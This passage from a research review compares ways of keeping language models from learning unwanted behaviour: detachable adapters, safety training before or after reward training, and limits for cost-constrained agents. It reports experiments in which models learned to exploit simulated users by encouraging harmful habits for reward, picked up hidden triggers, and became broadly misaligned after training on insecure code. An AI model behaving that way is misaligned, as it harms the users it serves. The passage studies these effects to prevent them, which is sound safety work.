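Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. They train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it, attach a second adapter, and train the second on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts little pressure on the second to learn it. Before deployment, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

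The adapter method helps when no prompt can produce the unwanted behaviour. In one test, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher that moves the first letter of each word forward by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt couldn't work because the model didn't know the cipher and so couldn't write in it on request. With the adapter method, the model learned to answer in French without reliably picking up the cipher.

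The basic version of the method also left far fewer unexpected triggers. In three settings where inoculation prompts had created them, Riché and colleagues found no new ones, even with an automated search for harmful prompts. They call the search weak evidence, since other triggers may exist. The basic version, however, kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of it but brought back some triggers. Averaged over nine settings, the adapter methods offered the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

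With the adapter method, Riché and colleagues store a bad habit in separate weights so that they can discard it. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly stored knowledge of danger in a separate network, the safety critic, but their aim was to keep it.

### Safety training before or after reward training

Developers must also choose whether to teach safety before or after they reward a model for doing tasks. If safety comes first, it can influence what the model tries during reward training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one environment, the model acted as a life coach and was rewarded according to a simulated user's predicted satisfaction. Half the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drinking, so a model could earn reward by encouraging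 those habits.

Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no tendency to exploit these users. Two base models of the same size, which had no safety training, exploited them about as much as the smallest chat models did. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, but a chat model also differs from its base model in other ways, such as how well it follows the instruction to act as a coach.

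The protection works through sampling. The algorithm generates five answers to each prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so it can reinforce only what the model already produces. Each run included about 300 prompts from susceptible users, which yielded about 1,500 answers. If the model starts out giving harmful encouragement 1% of the time, about 15 of those answers will contain it. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, probably none will. Training on answers from another source removes this protection, because those answers can include things the model would never have written.

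Such a buffer can fail. A chat model with 4 billion parameters resisted for the first half of training, then began to exploit susceptible users more than the two smallest models did. It had started with no measurable tendency to exploit anyone, like the larger models that kept resisting, so its early answers gave no sign of the change.

The effect of model size on exploitation depends on the task. In the coaching environment, larger models were less exploitative, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They were more exploitative in a general advice task and a political discussion task, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the model in the advice task that it was a therapist, the correlation disappeared. The role apparently made larger models more cautious, while without it they were better at identifying which users wanted approval.

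If safety training comes first, its effects also have to last through later training. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Lu and colleagues' small model lost many of its refusals while learning arithmetic, but the models in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* kept their safeguards.

*OrthAlign* (2025) compares the two orders directly, training for harmlessness and helpfulness in turn. However, it uses preference data (examples of better and worse answers) instead of a reward for completing tasks.

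| Order of training | Harmless answers | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

The averages are close, but each quality was stronger when trained last. *OrthAlign* is a method for keeping the two qualities from interfering with each other, so the order could matter more in ordinary training.

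These results support teaching safety both before and after reward training. Early safety training makes the model less likely to find a harmful strategy and be rewarded for it, and later safety training can restore what reward training has weakened. The later training should cover situations that resemble the reward training, since 10,000 ordinary conversations did not fully remove the effects of training on insecure code.

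### How far this applies to agents with a cost limit

The broad spread of bad behaviour probably doesn't carry over to a robot that starts from random weights. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on what a language model has already learned about people, including the kind of person who would secretly write insecure code. The robot has no such associations, so spending too long in the river early in training shouldn't make it careless about unrelated rules.

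The experiments also differ in how the model learned the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues taught it directly, with thousands of examples. A relaxed cost limit only stops penalising violations. The agent gets plenty of practice at them if they help it earn reward, as on the short route through the river, but otherwise it may stop committing them by itself.

More likely, an agent could learn to violate a limit only under certain conditions, because any policy network learns which actions go with which observations. If an agent practised with a loose limit in calm water and a tight one in rough water, it might still exceed the tight limit whenever the water is calm. The matched-run test should therefore include situations that resemble the permissive phase, as well as unfamiliar ones. A test limited to the final training conditions could miss the habit, just as the plain questions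 missed the effects of insecure code.

A trainer could also try a version of inoculation by showing the agent its current limit. An agent that sees a limit of fifteen minutes can associate long stays in the water with that limit, and learn to behave differently when the limit is three. None of the experiments described here tested this, though Sootla and colleagues show their agents the remaining budget for a different purpose. As with an inoculation prompt, there is a risk that the cue appears when it shouldn't, since a display that wrongly showed fifteen minutes could bring back the long stays.

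The token-budget curricula for language models would be a convenient place to start. They relax a real limit, the model learns from its own answers, and a violation does no harm. After training, a researcher could put the original, generous budget or a similar phrase in the prompt and count how often the model goes back to giving long answers.
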